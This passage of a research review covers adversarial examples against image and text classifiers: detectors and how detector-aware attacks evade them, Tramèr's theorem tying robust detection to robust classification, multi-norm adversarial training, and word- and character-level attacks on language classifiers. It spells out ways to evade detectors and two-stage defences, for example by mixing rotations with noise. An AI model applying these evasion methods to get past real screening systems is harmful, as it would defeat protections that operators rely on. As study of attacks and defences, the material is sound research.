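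They attribute the gap to the shape of the perturbations. Most of the L-infinity perturbations look like noise, which CLIP is sensitive to, while those from Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool tend to follow the edges of objects. Size may also explain the gap, since the L-infinity attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, whereas Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

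A much older kind of method, a formula that estimates image noise, matched the CLIP detector on FGSM, the easiest attack. Both scored 99.6% on one classifier. On Carlini-Wagner images, the formula scored 50.5%, practically chance, while the CLIP detector scored 78.0%. A high score on FGSM is therefore weak evidence that a detector responds to anything specific to adversarial examples.

"Zero-shot" also needs a qualification, because Krakover and colleagues chose the phrases by how well they worked on validation data and used both clean and altered images to choose how to combine them. For one of the four classifiers, the validation results are identical to the reported test results for all seven attacks.

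The study also shows that transfer can fail within a single norm. It tested a detector that measures how far a network's activations are from those typical of each class. On ResNet34, a version of the detector tuned for PGD had an AUROC of 91.5% on PGD images, while a version without that tuning had 13.1%, so far below 50% that it must usually have rated clean images as more suspicious than PGD images. On ConvNeXt, the version without tuning did slightly better than the tuned one. Both versions had the same score on FGSM, even though it is an L-infinity attack like PGD.

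*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar et al., 2026) covers a wider range of families. Its detector makes a second version of each image by rounding pixel values to prime numbers. For instance, a value of 0.38 becomes 38 on a scale of 100, then 37 or 41, depending on a secret bit for that position. The detector finds the image's nearest neighbours among reference images, once by the network's activations and once by the rounded pixels. If an attack has changed the activations much more than the pixels, the two sets of neighbours match poorly. The detector passes six measures of this mismatch to an SVM.

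On CIFAR-10, accuracy was between 95.1% and 98.0% for twelve attacks, including L-infinity attacks, patches, rotations and changes to a few pixels. Gaussian blur was the exception at 85.7%, because it changes the activations and the rounded pixels in similar ways. These results measure coverage of many families, not transfer to unseen ones.

The word "provable" in the title refers to theorems that give a lower limit on the gap between clean and altered images. That limit can be zero, and the proofs rely on assumptions about how the network responds to small changes, so the theorems don't guarantee that the detector will catch every perturbation up to a given size.

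### Attackers who know about the detector

The detection scores so far were measured against attackers who try to fool the classifier but ignore the detector. This is a serious limitation, because a seller whose photographs keep disappearing from the marketplace would soon suspect that a detector is in use. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers who took detectors into account could bypass ten published ones.

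Such an attacker has two goals at once, a wrong label and a low suspicion score. One common way to combine them is to

maximise L(x + δ, y) − λ · D(x + δ) over all allowed perturbations δ,

where D is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to evading it.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* reports tests of its own detector and four older types against attackers who know about the detector. The new detector's AUROC was 76.9% to 86.0%. Against unaware attackers, it was 98% or more on the same two datasets and a closely related model. The older detectors did worse than the new one against aware attackers, at 61.7% to 78.4%.

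| Dataset | Detector | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Flow (warping) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New detector | 82.4% | 78.6% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best older detector for each attack | 74.1% | 70.8% | 65.1% |
| STL-10 | New detector | 86.0% | 81.4% | 84.1% |
| STL-10 | Best older detector for each attack | 78.4% | 76.2% | 71.1% |

The families' order of difficulty was more consistent across these five detectors than across the five in MEAD. PGD was the easiest attack to detect for every detector on both datasets, and warping was the hardest in every case except the new detector on STL-10. The order may still reflect the strength of each attack, since the budgets were not matched across families.

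Kaul and colleagues tested their detector against attackers who knew its full design except for the secret bits. Accuracy fell from about 97% to between 84% and 90% on three datasets. The attackers had less than full white-box access, so the result depends on keeping the bits secret.

*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) studies whether a detector built for one network can be adapted when the operator replaces that network, and finds that adapting it generally works better than training a new one. The final tests use only detector-aware attacks. All four test attacks, including a modified Carlini-Wagner attack, use L-infinity budgets, so the study doesn't show whether the adapted detector would work against attacks bounded in other norms.

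Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no adaptive tests on NeuroTrace, and Krakover and colleagues and Yang and colleagues report none. Their high scores measure how well the detectors catch attackers who aren't trying to evade them. Such detectors can still be useful, because many attackers probably just run standard software.

### A robust detector gives a robust classifier

A detector that withstands the researchers' own adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, avoids this problem by working out what would follow if a detector resisted every attack.

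He treats a detector as a classifier with one extra answer, "reject". Let d be any metric, meaning a measure of distance that satisfies a few basic rules. The detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if

- it gives x itself the right label, and
- for every image x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, it either gives the right label or rejects x̂.

The first condition excludes a detector that simply rejects everything.

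Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build an ordinary classifier, with no "reject" option, that is robust at distance ε/2 on the same images. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for an image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector doesn't reject, and use the label of x′.
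3. If there is no such image, pick a label at random.

To see why this works, suppose that the detector is robust on x at distance ε and that an attacker has moved x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If the detector labels x̂ in step 1, the label is right, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If the classifier goes on to step 2 and finds an x′, the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from the original:

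d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is also within the range where the detector either gives the right label or rejects. The detector didn't reject x′, so its label for x′ is right. Step 3 never happens, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector doesn't reject x.

A simple example shows why the distance halves. Suppose a single number represents each object, 0 for a knife and 1 for a spoon. The detector answers "knife" up to 0.2 and "spoon" from 0.8, and rejects everything in between. It is robust on both objects at distance 0.7, since an attacker who starts from the knife can reach at most 0.7, which the detector still rejects.

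If the attacker moves the knife to 0.35, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 0.70, finds that the detector accepts only values up to 0.2 in that range, and outputs "knife". But no classifier can be robust on both objects at distance 0.7, because 0.5 is within that distance of both and a classifier has to give it one label, while the detector can reject it.

Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

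### The reverse result

Tramèr also proves the converse, that given a classifier robust at distance ε/2, one can build a detector robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise, it returns the classifier's label for x̂.

Suppose this detector accepted some x̂ within ε of x and gave it a wrong label. Every image within ε/2 of x̂ would then get the same wrong label, including the one halfway between x and x̂. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so this can't happen.

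This detector loses accuracy on clean images because it rejects any image that is too close to a class boundary. In the worst case, its accuracy on clean images falls to the original classifier's robust accuracy. A classifier built from a detector, by contrast, is at least as accurate on clean images as the detector.

Tramèr states the converse for any metric too, but the proof requires an image halfway between two others. Such an image always exists under the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, but it may not under L0, where two images that differ in five pixels have no image exactly halfway between them.

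### Twelve claims out of fourteen

The constructed classifier is far too slow to use, since searching all the images around an input is generally intractable. Tramèr argues that it is still surprising because it needs no extra training data. Researchers don't know how to make classifiers much more robust by using more computing time per image, and the main obstacle seems to be a lack of training data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but much less on new ones.

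The theorem therefore gives a quick check on published detectors. Take the detector's claimed result at distance ε and compare it with the best known classifier at ε/2. If the detector's figure is much higher, its designers have either made a breakthrough in robust classification without noticing or overestimated their detector. To convert published error rates into robust accuracy, Tramèr uses the lower limit

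1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's ordinary error rate).

Raghuram and colleagues' detector had a false-positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of adaptive attacks, and used a classifier with an error rate of 5%. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56% on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 4. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% with a budget of 2.

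He checked 14 published detectors in this way, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best one known. The 12 include three of the detectors in MEAD:

| Detector | Dataset | L2 budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| KD-BU | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |

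Some of the gaps are small, and better classifiers since 2022 may have closed them. Many of the original papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. His check casts doubt on the idea that the detectors would do equally well against every attack within the same budget, but not on the measurements themselves. Later attacks broke several of the detectors.

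The same check works on newer detectors. After training on black-box attacks, NeuroTrace missed 6.7% of PGD images and raised no false alarms. The underlying classifier has an error rate of about 5%. If these results held for every attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, they would imply a classifier with at least 88% robust accuracy at 0.15, or about 38/255. Tramèr's best classifier had 44% robust accuracy at only 13/255. An attacker who knew about NeuroTrace could therefore very probably evade it much more often.

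Certified defences are useful to compare because their results can't be overestimates. A certified classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% with 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. In both cases, detection was almost exactly as hard as classification at half the budget.

### What the theorem implies for each family

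The theorem applies to one metric at a time. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, a detector robust to L-infinity perturbations of 8/255 gives a classifier robust to 4/255. An L2 budget of 0.5 becomes 0.25, and an L1 budget of 12 becomes 6. A detector robust to L-infinity attacks guarantees robust classification only for those L2 perturbations that also fall within the halved L-infinity budget.

For attackers who can find the best perturbation, the hardest norm for detectors is therefore the hardest norm for classifiers at half the perturbation size. In the MEAD results, the hardest norm varied from one detector to the next, but those attackers ignored the detector, so the results don't contradict this. Tramèr also points out that some known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. For example, where robust classification provably requires more training data or lower accuracy on clean images,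 so does robust detection at twice the perturbation size.

The theorem doesn't cover patch attacks, because the size of a patch isn't a metric. Suppose one 5 × 5 patch in the top left corner turns x into x̂, and another in the bottom right corner turns x̂ into x′. The smallest single patch that would turn x into x′ covers nearly the whole image, so patch size violates the triangle inequality, which the proof requires.

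The proof also fails for an attacker who can choose between norms. Suppose the attacker uses half the L1 budget to change 12 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.5. The slow classifier has to search around the altered image within each norm's half-budget, because the attacker's choice of norm is unknown. It may then reach an image x′ by changing every value by a further 4/255. That image differs from the original by about 54 in L1 norm and by at least 0.48 in a single value, far beyond both full budgets, so the detector might accept it with a wrong label.

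Tramèr suggests that similar arguments would extend a known trade-off between types of perturbation from classifiers to detectors. His construction alone doesn't show this when each type has its own budget. Detecting attacks from several families at once may therefore be easier relative to classifying them than the factor of two implies.

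## Giving altered inputs the right label across families

The marketplace doesn't need to detect that a seller altered a photograph if its model still labels the knife "knife". The usual way to build such a model is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made during training.

### Why training fits one family

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst allowed version of each image:

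minimise over θ the sum over i of max L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with the maximum over all δ in Δ.

Δ is the set of allowed perturbations, for example those with an L-infinity norm of at most 8/255. In each training step, an attack such as PGD works on the attacker's maximization by searching for a damaging δ for every image in a small batch. The training algorithm then works on the defender's minimization by adjusting θ to lower the loss on those altered images.

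Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, use Danskin's theorem to justify treating δ as fixed while the training algorithm updates θ. The theorem states that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but adversarial training has held up well in tests.

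Perturbations outside Δ never enter the sum in this formula, so the model is trained to resist only one family of attacks. A CIFAR-10 network that Maini and colleagues trained against L-infinity attacks labelled 50.7% of images correctly under such attacks, but only 16.0% under L1 attacks. In 2026, Talluri also found that models trained against L-infinity attacks were least robust to L1 attacks.

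Models can even specialise in one budget. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate CIFAR-10 networks with different L-infinity budgets and tested each network at every budget. Three of the five networks show the pattern:

| Budget in training | No attack | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **95.1%** | 8.9% | 0.0% |
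| 2/255 | 91.1% | **79.3%** | 28.7% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 75.8% | **43.1%** |

In each column, the network trained at that budget has the best figure. Training with a large budget also protects against attacks with smaller budgets, but it lowers accuracy.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

The obvious remedy is to train against several families at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that in some cases this can't work, however good the training. Their example has two classes, +1 and −1, and two kinds of input feature:

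- One strong feature equals the true label y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose p₀ is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.08. A single weak feature points to the right class only about 53% of the time. The sum of all 10,000 almost always points to the right class, because it averages 800 for one class and −800 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100.

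An L-infinity attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.16, can move the sum by 1,600, from 800 to −800, but can't change the sign of the strong feature. An L1 attacker whose changes may add up to 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, but can move the sum by only 2.

| What the classifier uses | No attack | L-infinity attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
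| Sum of weak features | About 100% | About 0% | About 100% |

Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier, however it combines the features, can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

This is because the attackers can make the two classes look identical. If the L-infinity attacker alters an input from class +1, the sum is around −800 and the strong feature is still +1 in 95% of cases. If the L1 attacker reverses the strong feature of an input from class −1, the sum is again around −800 and the strong feature is +1 in 95% of cases. A classifier that labels 70% of the first group correctly therefore labels 70% of the second group wrongly. The same holds with the classes swapped, so across both attacks the classifier is wrong as often as it is right.

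Tramèr and Boneh call two types of perturbation mutually exclusive if no classifier can do better than chance on average against both. (They write the condition as an average error of at least 1/C for C classes. That equals chance only when there are two classes, as in their proofs.)

They also show that robustness to L-infinity changes and robustness to small rotations or shifts are nearly mutually exclusive in a similar setup. There the features lie on a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions. A classifier can resist this by ignoring those positions and relying on the weak features elsewhere, but then an L-infinity attacker can fool it. The average error across the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For example, shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 49.

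### From the toy model to photographs

The proof shows that a trade-off between families can come from the data, in which case a larger network or a better training method would not remove it. But the trade-off depends on the budgets. With an L-infinity budget of 0.12, the attacker could lower the sum only from 800 to −400, and the two groups of altered inputs would no longer look the same.

It also doesn't show that photographs behave like the toy model. Tramèr and Boneh say such distributions are much simpler than real data and aren't necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesise that current models rely on superficial statistics that resemble the toy model's features. People can still recognise most photographs altered within the usual budgets, so the photographs seem to keep the information needed for the right label under all three norms.

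The trade-off was much milder in their CIFAR-10 experiments. With an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of about 7.8, a network trained only against L-infinity attacks reached 71.0% accuracy on them, and one trained only against L1 attacks reached 66.2% on those. Without a trade-off, a single network could reach up to 66.2% against an attacker who can choose either type. The best network trained on both types reached 61.1%.

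The networks trained on both types of attack labelled every training image correctly under attack, so resisting one type conflicted with resisting the other only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised the training images because they couldn't find features that resist both types. Too little training data could have the same effect, and would be easier to fix.

Kang, Sun and colleagues also found in 2019 that training a network against one type of attack didn't always help against another, and sometimes made the network more vulnerable to it. They tested 32 attacks of five types on networks trained on 100 classes of ImageNet.

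### Average, maximum and steepest direction

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train against several families. Both run every attack on every training image. The average method trains on all the altered versions, while the maximum method, which corresponds to the worst-case score, trains only on the version with the highest loss. If three attacks produce losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4, the average method minimizes their mean of 0.7, and the maximum method minimizes the 1.4.

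Because these attacks run separately, none of them can use the extra room that the other norms allow. Maini and colleagues replaced them with a single attack that can switch norms at every step, called multi steepest descent (MSD). From the current perturbation δ, it computes one candidate for each norm p:

δₚ = Projₚ(δ + vₚ).

Here vₚ is the step that raises the loss fastest for a fixed length in norm p, and Projₚ moves the result to the nearest point within that norm's budget. MSD keeps the candidate with the highest loss and starts the next step from there. The final perturbation is always within at least one of the budgets.

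They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1:

| Training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Maximum | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
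| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The last column shows the worst-case score, often called union accuracy. MSD reached 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for the better of the two earlier methods. Its accuracy on L-infinity attacks was only 2.7 points lower than that of the network trained on those alone, and its accuracy on L2 attacks was slightly higher than the L2 network's. Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy on a single norm, as *S2O* (2026) notes, and MSD came within a point of that limit. Almost every image it misclassified under any attack was therefore also misclassified under L-infinity attacks.

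The maximum method did worse than the average method on the score it is meant to improve. On MNIST it did better, scoring 42.1% to the average method's 34.9%, while MSD scored 58.4%. The older methods were also hard to tune. On MNIST, the maximum method exceeded 40% in only a tenth of the configurations that Maini and colleagues tried, whereas MSD exceeded 50% in about 40% of them.

### A shortcut on handwritten digits

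On MNIST, a simple dataset, separate networks can resist attacks in each norm quite well. But Tramèr and Boneh got only about 50% union accuracy from a single network trained against attacks in all three norms. They traced part of the problem to how networks learn to resist L-infinity attacks on digits.

Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of 0. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise them to 0.3 at most, so a network trained against this attacker learns to ignore any value below 0.3. An L1 or L2 attacker can raise a few pixels well above 0.3, and this often changes the network's label. But changing a pixel's value below 0.3 doesn't affect the network's output, so the gradient there is zero and gives PGD no information about whether a larger change would work.

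This problem is called gradient masking. It makes a network look robust in training as well as in testing, because the gradient attacks used in training fail, which keeps the loss low. Attacks that need no gradients, such as the Boundary Attack, still succeed. Maini and colleagues found the same thresholds in their networks, but fewer of them after MSD training.

### Attackers who mix families

A model with good union accuracy may still fail against an attack that mixes families. Tramèr and Boneh tested attackers who use a share β of one family's budget and 1 − β of another's on the same image.

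On a linear classifier, mixing two norms gains the attacker nothing. If the best L-infinity attack lowers the score by a and the best L1 attack lowers it by b, the best mixture lowers it by

βa + (1 − β)b,

which is never more than the larger of a and b. Real networks behaved much the same way. Mixing the two norms cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Combining L-infinity changes with rotations and shifts did more damage, lowering accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, even though the attacker used only part of each budget. A rotation changes which pixels the network relies on, so its effect doesn't simply add to that of the L-infinity changes.

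### Sixteen models and 180 attacks

Union accuracy over three norms is a poor guide to accuracy under attacks such as warping. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on nine attack types, each at 20 strengths. The types were the three norms, recolouring, warping, a second kind of distortion called Elastic, two attacks on JPEG data, and attacks limited by the learned distance LPIPS. No model had been trained on all nine types.

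Like Kang and colleagues, Dai and colleagues compare each model with networks trained against the attack itself. Their competitiveness ratio for a model h and an attack P is

100 × (accuracy of h under P) / (best achievable accuracy under P).

Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy, so the researchers estimate it by training a fairly small network, ResNet-18, against that attack. A larger model can therefore score more than 100. The benchmark reports the average and lowest ratios over all 180 attacks.

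The best average was 67.76, but no model's lowest ratio exceeded 3.30. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a program that always answers "cat" is right 10% of the time under any attack. Its ratio is at least 10 for every attack, because the best achievable accuracy can't exceed 100%. Each of the 16 models therefore did worse than random guessing against at least one attack.

That result comes from the worst of 180 attacks, some of them much stronger than anything the models had trained on, so it doesn't mean the models were useless against most attacks. But the benchmark scores one attack at a time, and an attacker who could pick a different attack for each image would cause even more errors.

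The model with the highest average ratio had trained on all three norms with extra data, while the model with the highest minimum ratio had trained on LPIPS attacks. Warping and Elastic were the hardest attack types overall. In further tests with LPIPS training, extra images raised the average ratio but barely changed the minimum. Longer training also raised the average, but it lowered the minimum because the networks became more vulnerable to Elastic attacks.

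The benchmark excludes models whose output is random or that run an optimisation while classifying, because its attacks may give inaccurate results on them. This rules out many purification defences, which use a generative model to clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. These defences don't have to be trained on any attack family, so they could in principle work across families. But one may score well only because the attack couldn't compute useful gradients through the cleaning process.

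### Adding families after training

Developers can't train a model against an attack that nobody has invented yet. Dai and colleagues returned to this problem in 2025 with continual robust training, which first trains a model against one family of attacks, then briefly retrains it whenever a new attack appears.

They add a penalty to adversarial training that discourages attacks from moving the model's class scores, even when the label stays right. If h(x) is the list of scores before the model converts them to probabilities, the penalty is proportional to the average over training images of

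max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂,

where x′ ranges over the allowed versions of x. The two CIFAR-10 networks below both trained only on L2 attacks:

| Training | No attack | L2 | Warping | L-infinity | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| With penalty | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |

The penalty raised accuracy on warped images by 46 points, although the training set contained none. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than two points, but it roughly doubled the training time.

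Dai and colleagues also prove that the difference between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the scores. When the attacks are L2 and warping, the limit has one term for each. Training on L2 attacks directly reduces only the L2 term, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee better results on warping, and the evidence for them comes from the experiment.

A wider test by Dai and colleagues gave a less encouraging result. They trained ten networks on either L2 or L-infinity attacks, with various penalties, and tested them on twelve attacks. The best union accuracy, meaning the share of images a network classified correctly under all twelve attacks, was 8.4%, again below the 10% that guessing would give with ten classes. That network's accuracy on the hardest single attack was 26.6%, so different attacks evidently fooled it on different images.

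Retraining on a new attack can also undo earlier training. Without the penalty, retraining the network on warping alone reduced its accuracy on L2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the penalty in both stages of training, accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

The best-known version of the method used the penalty and kept sampling older attacks during retraining. After four attacks had been introduced one by one, it had a union accuracy of 34.9% and had taken about 27 hours to train. Training from scratch on all four with the maximum method gave 37.4% but took 61 hours. Training from scratch also did better on the study's two other datasets, so the main advantage of continual training is speed.

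### Choosing which attack to train on

The average and maximum methods need more computation as the number of attacks grows, because they run every attack at every step. Picking one attack at random at each step takes less computation. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, instead treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler deciding which slot machine to play.

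The CAS method scores each attack by how quickly the loss on that attack has been falling and how training on it seems to have affected the other attacks. Rarely chosen attacks get a bonus so that CAS keeps checking them. It then picks attacks at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores.

The researchers first measured how training on one type of attack affects robustness to others. They took a CIFAR-10 network trained on L-infinity attacks, retrained it briefly on one attack at a time, and recorded the changes in accuracy on the others. Training on norm-limited attacks helped against most of the other types, such as blur and fog, but training on most of those types reduced robustness to norm-limited attacks.

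They then retrained networks on 21 attacks. In the accuracies below, the three norms together count for half and the other 18 attacks for half. The times are averages over three datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 33.5% | None |
| Random choice | 51.4% | 40 minutes |
| CAS | 51.8% | 40 minutes |
| PCGrad (every attack at every step) | 52.1% | 13.3 hours |

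Including the attacks in training added about 18 points. CAS beat random choice by only 0.4 points, about the same as the variation between repeated runs. Its advantage was clearer on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where it scored 57.8% against 55.9% for random choice. The study averages results over the 21 attacks, so it doesn't show how many images the networks would label correctly under every attack.

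### Telling the model what to expect

A single model has to compromise between families, but it could compromise less if the attack were specified in advance. Hou and Liu built a network that takes the L-infinity budget as a second input. Most of the network stays the same, while a small added part rescales its internal features according to the budget.

On CIFAR-10, this network came close to the separately trained ones. Its accuracy was 93.9% without an attack and 45.2% under an attack of 8/255, compared with 95.1% and 43.1% for the corresponding separately trained networks. On Tiny ImageNet, where the network was larger, its accuracy at 8/255 was only 21.8%, compared with 39.6% for the separately trained network.

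Attackers don't announce their budgets, so the marketplace would have to guess them. Hou and Liu report that their network also transfers fairly well when the stated and actual budgets differ. But the figures for matched budgets come from different settings of the network, so a marketplace that must choose one setting in advance can't count on getting all of them.

### Sorting inputs by perturbation type

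The marketplace might instead infer the family from the photograph. *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a two-stage system called PROTECTOR. The first stage predicts the type of perturbation, and the second passes the image to a classifier trained against that type.

An attacker could fool the first stage into sending the image to the wrong specialist, but Maini and colleagues argue that a perturbation that does this will tend to be less effective against the second stage. They prove this for a toy task, where they also prove that different types of perturbation produce different distributions of inputs.

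The example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones illustrates such a trade-off if the L-infinity budget is 0.12 instead of 0.16. Suppose the first stage adds up the weak features. If the sum is above 600 or below −600, the system treats the weak features as intact and uses the sign of the sum. Otherwise, it treats the input as a possible L-infinity attack and uses the strong feature.

A typical input from class +1 has a sum of 800. An L1 attacker can reverse the strong feature, but the sum stays near 800, so the system uses the sum and gets the label right. An L-infinity attacker can lower the sum to −400, but then the system uses the strong feature, which this attacker can't reverse.

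The system uses the sum only if it is above 600 or below −600. The L-infinity attacker cannot push the sum below −600, and a sum above 600 still gives the right label.

| System | L-infinity attack of 0.12 | L1 attack of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 0% |
| Sum of weak features only | About 0% | About 100% |
| Two stages | 93% | 98% |

With a budget of 0.16, the attacker can move the sum to −800, and the system gives the wrong label with high confidence. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem covers this case because a two-stage system is still a classifier. Sorting can help only if the families leave different traces even when the attacker tries to hide them.

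Maini and colleagues report that, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR beat earlier defences based on adversarial training by over 5% against the union of L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. It also did much better on a wider set of attacks that included spatial changes and recolouring. These results are the best evidence that identifying the perturbation type can help a model give the right label.

The first stage doesn't need to send every image to the right specialist. If a perturbation is small enough to fit all three norm budgets, every specialist has been trained to resist it, so it matters little which one receives the image. Mistakes are harmful when a perturbation fits only one budget and the image goes to a specialist for another.

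Sorting inputs by attack family is riskier when attackers mix families or use a new one. Tramèr and Boneh describe a simple system for CIFAR-10 that looks for the black corners left by rotating an image. It sends images with these corners to a network trained on rotations and shifts, and all others to one trained on L-infinity attacks. Judging by the two networks' separate scores, the system would average about 77% over the two attack types, compared with 73.0% for a single network trained on both with the average method.

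But an attacker could rotate the image slightly and then add L-infinity noise. The black corners left by the rotation would lead the first stage to send the image to the rotation specialist, whose accuracy under L-infinity attacks was 0.0%. An unseen type of attack poses a similar problem, because the first stage has to choose a specialist even if none is suitable.

An attacker can also target the first stage. Tramèr's later theorem on detection, which equates robust detection with robust classification at half the distance, gives a reason to doubt that any first stage can easily be made reliable. A fair test therefore has to attack both stages together and look for a perturbation that makes the final label wrong, whichever stage fails.

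Several systems combine specialists rather than relying on only one. *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (2021) reports better union results than the average method, the maximum method and MSD. However, specialists take up memory and don't always improve accuracy. In Hou and Liu's comparison across L-infinity budgets, MoRE had five times as many parameters as a single network trained on randomly chosen budgets, but its average accuracy was lower, at 67.8% against 71.2%. That comparison varied only the budget, not the norm, so it didn't test what MoRE was designed for.

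*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) also chooses among robust specialists according to the input. Its union accuracy over three norms was 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD, and 39.7% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 35.8% for MSD. In the ImageNet test, it also had the highest accuracy on each norm separately, so it didn't raise its union accuracy by doing worse on any one norm.

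## Attack families in text, software and language models

The marketplace probably also screens the words in its listings, and norm-based families don't carry over to words. An attacker can change a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, but no change to a word is that small. As TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* points out, two pieces of text can't be truly indistinguishable unless they are identical. (NLP stands for natural language processing, and TextAttack is a library of attacks on text classifiers.)

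### Words instead of pixels

In text, the closest equivalent of an L0 budget is a limit on the number of changed words or letters. Such a limit is much less reliable than a small pixel budget at keeping the true label unchanged, because changing one letter can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "I would not recommend it" becomes "I would now recommend it".

In a real example from *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a classifier rated the film review "the acting is amateurish" negative. Three attacks each changed the rating to positive by altering only the last of the four words. Two of them misspelled it, as "amateirish" and "aateurish". The third replaced it with "enthusiastic", and most readers would agree that the new review is positive, so only the misspellings are adversarial examples in the strict sense.

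A text attacker also can't take small steps along a gradient, because a point halfway between two words isn't a word. The attacker has to choose from lists of replacements instead. A 20-word review with ten possible replacements for each word has 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, versions, so the attacker needs a way to decide which words to try first.

Researchers usually group text attacks by the unit they change:

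| Group | What changes | Example, starting from "The acting is amateurish." |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Letters within a word | "The acting is amateirish." |
| Word | Whole words | "The acting is unprofessional." |
| Sentence | The attacker adds or rephrases a sentence | "The acting is amateurish. I saw it on a Tuesday." |

*Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) adds a fourth group for attacks that combine these levels. It also counts typing mistakes as word-level changes, so "amateirish" could belong to either of the first two groups. Implementations of the same attack can also be classified differently. Asthana and colleagues list one implementation of TextBugger as black-box and character-level, and another as white-box and mixed.

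### Inferring the attacker's access from a sentence

In *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021) tried to infer an attacker's properties without identifying the attack. They ran 11 attacks on three language models trained to judge sentiment or detect abuse, then trained simple classifiers on the activity inside the attacked model. Each classifier made one binary distinction, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

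| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Did the attacker have white-box or black-box access? | 74% |
| Did the attack change words or characters? | 75% |
| Did the attack try to keep the language coherent? | 78% |

These results suggest that families leave traces in text, but the families were small and overlapped. The study lists only two of its 11 attacks, HotFlip and TextBugger, as white-box. A classifier that recognised those two would do well on the first question without learning anything general about access. The three attacks that didn't try to keep the language coherent all produce misspellings or odd characters, so the third question may largely have tested for those.

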